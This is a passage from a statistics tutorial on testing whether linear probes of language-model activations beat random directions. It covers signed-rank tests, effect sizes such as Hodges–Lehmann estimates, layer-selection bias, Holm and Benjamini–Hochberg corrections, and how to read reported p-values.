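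| Model | AUROC | Threshold from shuffled labels | Change in switching, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 0.580 | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 0.602 | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 0.574 | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

All three directions beat their shuffled-label thresholds, but removing the direction had a clear effect only in Qwen2.5-7B. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality predicts whether its direction matters, and that significance does not. Three models are too few to establish the claim about quality, but the claim about significance needs only one counterexample, and Llama-3.1-8B is a reasonable one.

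### The same advantage with more data

Suppose the paired differences are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.05 standard deviations in the probe's favour. The probe then has the lower loss on Φ(0.05) = 52% of test points. The sum of two randomly chosen differences is positive with probability Φ(0.05 × √2) = 0.528, so W⁺ will be about 52.8% of the total rank sum, instead of the 50% expected under the null.

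If f is the share of the rank sum in the probe's favour, then for a large number of independent test points n,

z ≈ (f − 0.5) × √(3n).

The advantage stays the same as n grows, but the p-value collapses:

| Test points | Points won | Typical z | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52% | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 52% | 1.5 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 52% | 4.9 | 5 in 10 million |
| 100,000 | 52% | 15.4 | below 10⁻⁵³ |

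If the differences in log loss have a standard deviation of 0.5, this advantage is 0.025. A difference in log loss is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities for the correct label, so the probe typically gives the correct label a probability about 2.5% higher than the random direction does (0.513 instead of 0.500, for example). Few people would deploy a monitor for an improvement that small, even if the p-value were very low.

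### Effect sizes to report beside p

The share of points won is the easiest effect size to understand. In the eight-statement example it is 6/8, or 75%. It doesn't measure how large the wins and losses are.

The matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation takes account of their ranks. Kerby (2014), in *The simple difference formula*, defines it as the favourable share of the rank sum minus the unfavourable share:

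r = (W⁺ − W⁻) / (W⁺ + W⁻) = (31 − 5)/36 = 0.72.

The effect size r runs from −1 if the random direction wins every pair to 1 if the probe does. A value of 0 means the rank sums are equal. In the example with a 52% win rate, r is only 0.056 at every sample size.

The Hodges–Lehmann estimate gives the probe's advantage in units of loss. To compute it, the researcher averages every pair of differences, including each difference paired with itself, and takes the median of these averages. The eight differences here give 36 averages with a median of 0.19, so the probe typically assigns the correct label about e^0.19 = 1.21 times the probability that the random direction does.

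Dropping the three smallest and three largest of the same 36 averages leaves a 96% confidence interval from −0.035 to 0.42, if the differences are symmetric and independent. The interval includes zero even though the one-sided p-value is 0.039, because a two-sided interval allows for error in both directions. The matching one-sided lower limit, found by dropping the five smallest averages and none of the largest, is just above zero, at 0.015. According to R's documentation, its version of the test can return both the estimate and an interval.

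The researcher should also report the gap in AUROC, which doesn't depend on how she converted scores to probabilities. She can get an interval for the gap by resampling the statements many times and recomputing both AUROCs each time. With 100 true and 100 false statements, a gap between 0.82 and 0.52 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.20 to 0.40.

Like the test itself, rank-based effect sizes can understate a few large losses. In the earlier example with 90 small gains and ten large losses, the probe does better than a coin on 90% of points, r is 0.62 and the Hodges–Lehmann estimate is +0.01, but the probe's average loss is 0.091 higher than the coin's. The report should therefore include the mean difference too.

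This kind of disagreement also occurs in real data. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim report wins, medians and means for each comparison between pretrained and random networks. The model MOMENT-Small beat its random copies on 21 of 26 datasets (two-sided p = 0.011), but the 95% interval for its mean gain ran from −1.20 to 5.46 percentage points. For MantisV2, the p-value was 0.116, but the interval for the mean gain excluded zero (0.16 to 5.08). MantisV2's mean gain was 2.58 points and its median gain only 0.80, because a few datasets had much larger gains than the rest.

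### Choosing the best of 80 layers

Suppose the researcher trains a probe at each of 80 layers, picks the one with the highest AUROC on her 200 held-out statements, and compares it with one random direction at that layer. This comparison favors the probe, because she gave the probes 80 chances to score high by chance and the random direction only one.

If all 80 probes were useless and their scores independent, the best would typically reach an AUROC of about 0.60, and at least one would pass a test at the 5% level 98% of the time. Real layers share much of their content, so the effect is smaller. If the 80 layers were equivalent to ten independent ones, the best useless probe would typically reach 0.56, and at least one would pass the test 40% of the time.

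For a fair comparison, the researcher has to use the same search over layers when building the null distribution. She draws a random direction, scores it at all 80 layers, fixing its sign on the training data at each layer, and keeps only its highest held-out AUROC. She repeats this for many random directions, then computes the empirical rank p-value as before, comparing the probe's best score with these maxima.

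Using the same random vector at every layer preserves some of the correlation between layers. Drawing a new vector for each layer would tend to give higher maxima and a stricter test. If the researcher also chose the token position or the probe's penalty by looking at the test results, the random baseline needs an equivalent selection step.

Aamir and Bin Adil used this kind of null when they scored individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention module. Their largest model has 1,920 heads. They shuffled the labels 200 times, recorded the highest AUROC among all the heads each time, and took the 95th percentile of these maxima as the threshold. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the best head reached 0.742, but the threshold was also 0.742. In four of the eight models, no head exceeded the threshold.

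Three heads in Qwen2.5-3B exceeded the 0.700 threshold, scoring at most 0.706, but they were in widely separated layers, and Aamir and Bin Adil treat them as noise. This is plausible, since eight independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 34% of the time.

They also required each head to beat the mean of its own shuffled scores by two standard deviations, and this rule worked badly. The best head in Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.840, well above the 0.821 threshold for the maximum, but failed this rule because its own threshold was 0.924. The shuffled scores had heavy tails, so the standard deviation predicted their upper percentiles poorly. Ranking the real score among the shuffled ones avoids this problem.

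For whole layers, they reported the best of roughly 30 layers without correcting for having picked the best. This probably didn't matter much. If the shuffled scores for Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 0.5, its reported score of 0.632 was about 3.3 standard deviations above that average, and multiplying the p-value by 30 still gives only about 0.015.

A simpler solution is to choose the layer without using the test data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) picked one of 32 layers by cross-validation on the training set, so the choice could not bias its evaluation scores. The researcher can then draw random directions only at the chosen layer.

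*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) repeated the whole layer selection inside each of 50 random splits of 444 programming tasks. Layer 30 was selected most often, but only 16 times, and layer 29 was selected 13 times. Neighbouring layers scored too closely to tell apart, so calling layer 30 "the" correctness layer would overstate the evidence.

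Choosing the best layer can bias the score itself very little. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) checked its layer selection with nested cross-validation, which chooses layers and scores them on separate data, and found a bias of at most 0.010. When many layers have a strong signal, picking the highest-scoring one raises the score only a little. The risk of bias is greatest when the signal is weak or the test set is small. Miglani and colleagues chose the best layer using the same scores they reported, in one case from only 19 programming problems. They acknowledge this and other flaws in their uncertainty estimates, and they make no claims of significance.

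### Two discoveries that disappeared

A pilot project that tried to extract factual knowledge from Qwen2.5-1.5B shows what happens when a search covers many more candidates than the null does. Its researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features and looked for features that responded to one kind of entity, such as people. They found 41 with at least 90% precision on held-out text, but 23 random directions passed the same check. With 24,576 candidates, even a test with a 5% false-positive rate would pass about 1,200 by chance, and this check was especially easy to pass because 63% of the entities in the test text were people.

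The researchers then required each feature to beat the best of 24,576 random directions. None did, but this doesn't prove that the features were meaningless. They tightened the check in two other ways at the same time, and each feature had only about eight usable activations, so the check could have missed real features.

In the other, clearer case, the researchers searched about 396,000 directions in the model's weights for neurons that promote particular programming idioms. They seemed to find some for all 13 idioms, and none among 500 random directions used for comparison. When they made the random search as wide as the real one, the neurons matched the idioms only 0.7 to 1.8 times as often as random directions did. For 11 of the 13 idioms, a random direction reached the best possible rank, as a real neuron had.

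The first result looked so good because the real neurons had almost 800 times as many chances to produce an extreme score as the comparison set did. The highest of 500 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean, while the highest of 396,000 is about 4.6.

### Correcting for several tests

Selection is one form of a more general problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* ran 300 film-review sentences through a randomly initialised BERT and correlated sentiment with each of many principal components at each layer. Some of these correlations had p-values below 0.05. The paper reports them uncorrected to show what such a scan produces, and notes that they would probably not pass a correction.

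A researcher who reports several tests, instead of only the best one, can adjust the p-values for multiple testing. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim applied Holm's correction to their seven signed-rank tests. The last column shows the same results with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

| Model | Raw p | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuTime | below 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| MOMENT-Small | 0.011 | 0.066 | 0.039 |
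| UniTS | 0.021 | 0.107 | 0.050 |
| Mantis | 0.053 | 0.210 | 0.092 |
| MOMENT-Large | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.105 |
| MantisV2 | 0.116 | 0.233 | 0.136 |
| MOMENT-Base | 0.143 | 0.233 | 0.143 |

With seven tests, Holm's multipliers run from 7 for the smallest p-value down to 1 for the largest. An adjusted value can't be lower than the adjusted value for a smaller p-value, which is why MOMENT-Base gets 0.233 instead of 0.143. Holm's correction limits the chance of making any false claim among the seven to 5%, no matter how the tests depend on one another.

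Benjamini–Hochberg ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its rank, here 7/1, 7/2, 7/3 and so on. If an adjusted value is higher than the adjusted value for the next larger p-value, it is lowered to match. This method controls the expected share of false positives among the results called significant. It counts MOMENT-Small as significant, which Holm's method does not, and leaves UniTS almost exactly at the threshold. Its usual guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a particular way.

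Holm's correction suits a paper with a few main claims, such as "these three concepts have probes that beat random directions". Benjamini–Hochberg is better for a first scan of thousands of neurons, when the researcher will follow up the candidates and can tolerate some false leads. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) still lists multiple-testing methods for this kind of screening as something statisticians could develop.

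Any correction for multiple tests has to cover every test the researcher ran, including the ones she doesn't report. With 80 tests, a rank p-value needs at least 1,599 random directions to reach Holm's strictest threshold. For a search over layers, the null based on maxima is usually more sensitive than Holm's correction because it accounts for correlation between layers.

### Large p-values

A p-value of 0.30 does not show that the probe is no better than the random direction, because the test may have been too weak to detect a difference. With 200 independent statements and a true advantage of 0.1 standard deviations, a one-sided test at the 5% level detects the advantage only about 39% of the time. Raising that to 80% would require about 650 statements.

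The confidence interval is more informative than the p-value here. If the largest advantage in the interval is too small to matter, a researcher can reasonably conclude that the probe has no useful advantage. If the interval includes both negligible and useful advantages, the result is inconclusive.

Aamir and Bin Adil write that removing the direction from Qwen2.5-1.5B "moves nothing", but the interval extends to −5.9 points, so it includes an effect as large as the −4.8 points in Qwen2.5-7B. The two estimates differ by only about one standard error. The Llama-3.1-8B interval extends only to −2.0 points, so it excludes a −4.8-point effect.

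Several results that are not significant individually can also be significant when combined. Greenland and colleagues give the example of five studies that each have p = 0.10, for which Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.01. The same would apply to a probe tested on five models if the tests were independent. Tests of five models on the same 200 statements would not be independent.

A one-sided p-value near 1 means the differences favour the random direction. It is not especially strong support for the null hypothesis, since a test that gives a p-value of 0.999 would give about 0.001 if run in the opposite direction. The researcher should first check whether she subtracted the losses in the wrong order or swapped the labels.

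If the code is correct, she should check the conversion to probabilities. Suppose the activations have shifted since she fitted the offset, and the probe now gives nearly every statement a probability of around 0.95 of being true. It can still rank the statements in the same order, which would keep its AUROC at 0.82. But compared with a random direction at chance, it does slightly better on the 100 true statements and much worse on the 100 false ones. The gains therefore get ranks 1 to 100 and the losses get ranks 101 to 200, so W⁺ is 5,050, compared with 10,050 expected under the null. That gives z = −6.1 and a p-value indistinguishable from 1, even though the direction still separates the classes well.

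The probe may also have learned a feature whose relationship to the label reverses on the new data, as happened when Marks and Tegmark's probes for likely text scored below chance on some truth datasets. A reversal can be interesting, but the researcher should test for it again on fresh data before claiming it, because her one-sided test was not designed to detect it.

### Reading a report sentence

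A hypothetical paper might report, "The probe outperformed a random direction (AUROC 0.82 against 0.52, n = 2,000 tokens, one-sided p below 10⁻⁵⁰)."

A reader can roughly estimate the effect size from a signed-rank test's p-value. A p-value of 10⁻⁵⁰ corresponds to z = 14.9. With 2,000 test points, the probe's share of the rank sum is then at least 69% and r is at least 0.39, by the formula above. That is a substantial advantage over this random direction on these tokens. The exact exponent adds almost no information, because a slight violation of the test's assumptions could change the p-value by many orders of magnitude. Greenland and colleagues recommend reporting such values as p < 0.001 or a similar limit.

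The sentence leaves out:

- **The number of prompts.** If 100 prompts supplied 20 tokens each, and the differences within a prompt had a correlation of 0.3, z would fall to 5.8 and p would be about 4 in a billion. With ten prompts of 200 tokens each, z would be 1.9 and p about 0.03.
- **The number of random directions and the spread of their scores.** Without these, the 0.52 is as hard to interpret as the 0.517 of Nguyen and colleagues.
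- **How the authors chose the layer.** The 0.82 could be the best of 80 scores on the same tokens.
- **The quantity they tested.** The paired test needs a loss for each token, so it can't have compared the two AUROCs.
- **The size and shape of the differences.** Readers need the share of tokens won, the Hodges–Lehmann estimate and the mean difference, with intervals, and a plot to show whether a few confident mistakes cancel out many small gains.
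- **The other tests they ran.** Nobody can correct for concepts, models or token positions that the paper doesn't mention.
- **A comparison with surface features.** A classifier that sees only length or vocabulary might also reach 0.82.
- **Any intervention.** Nothing in the sentence bears on whether the model's output would change if someone removed the direction.
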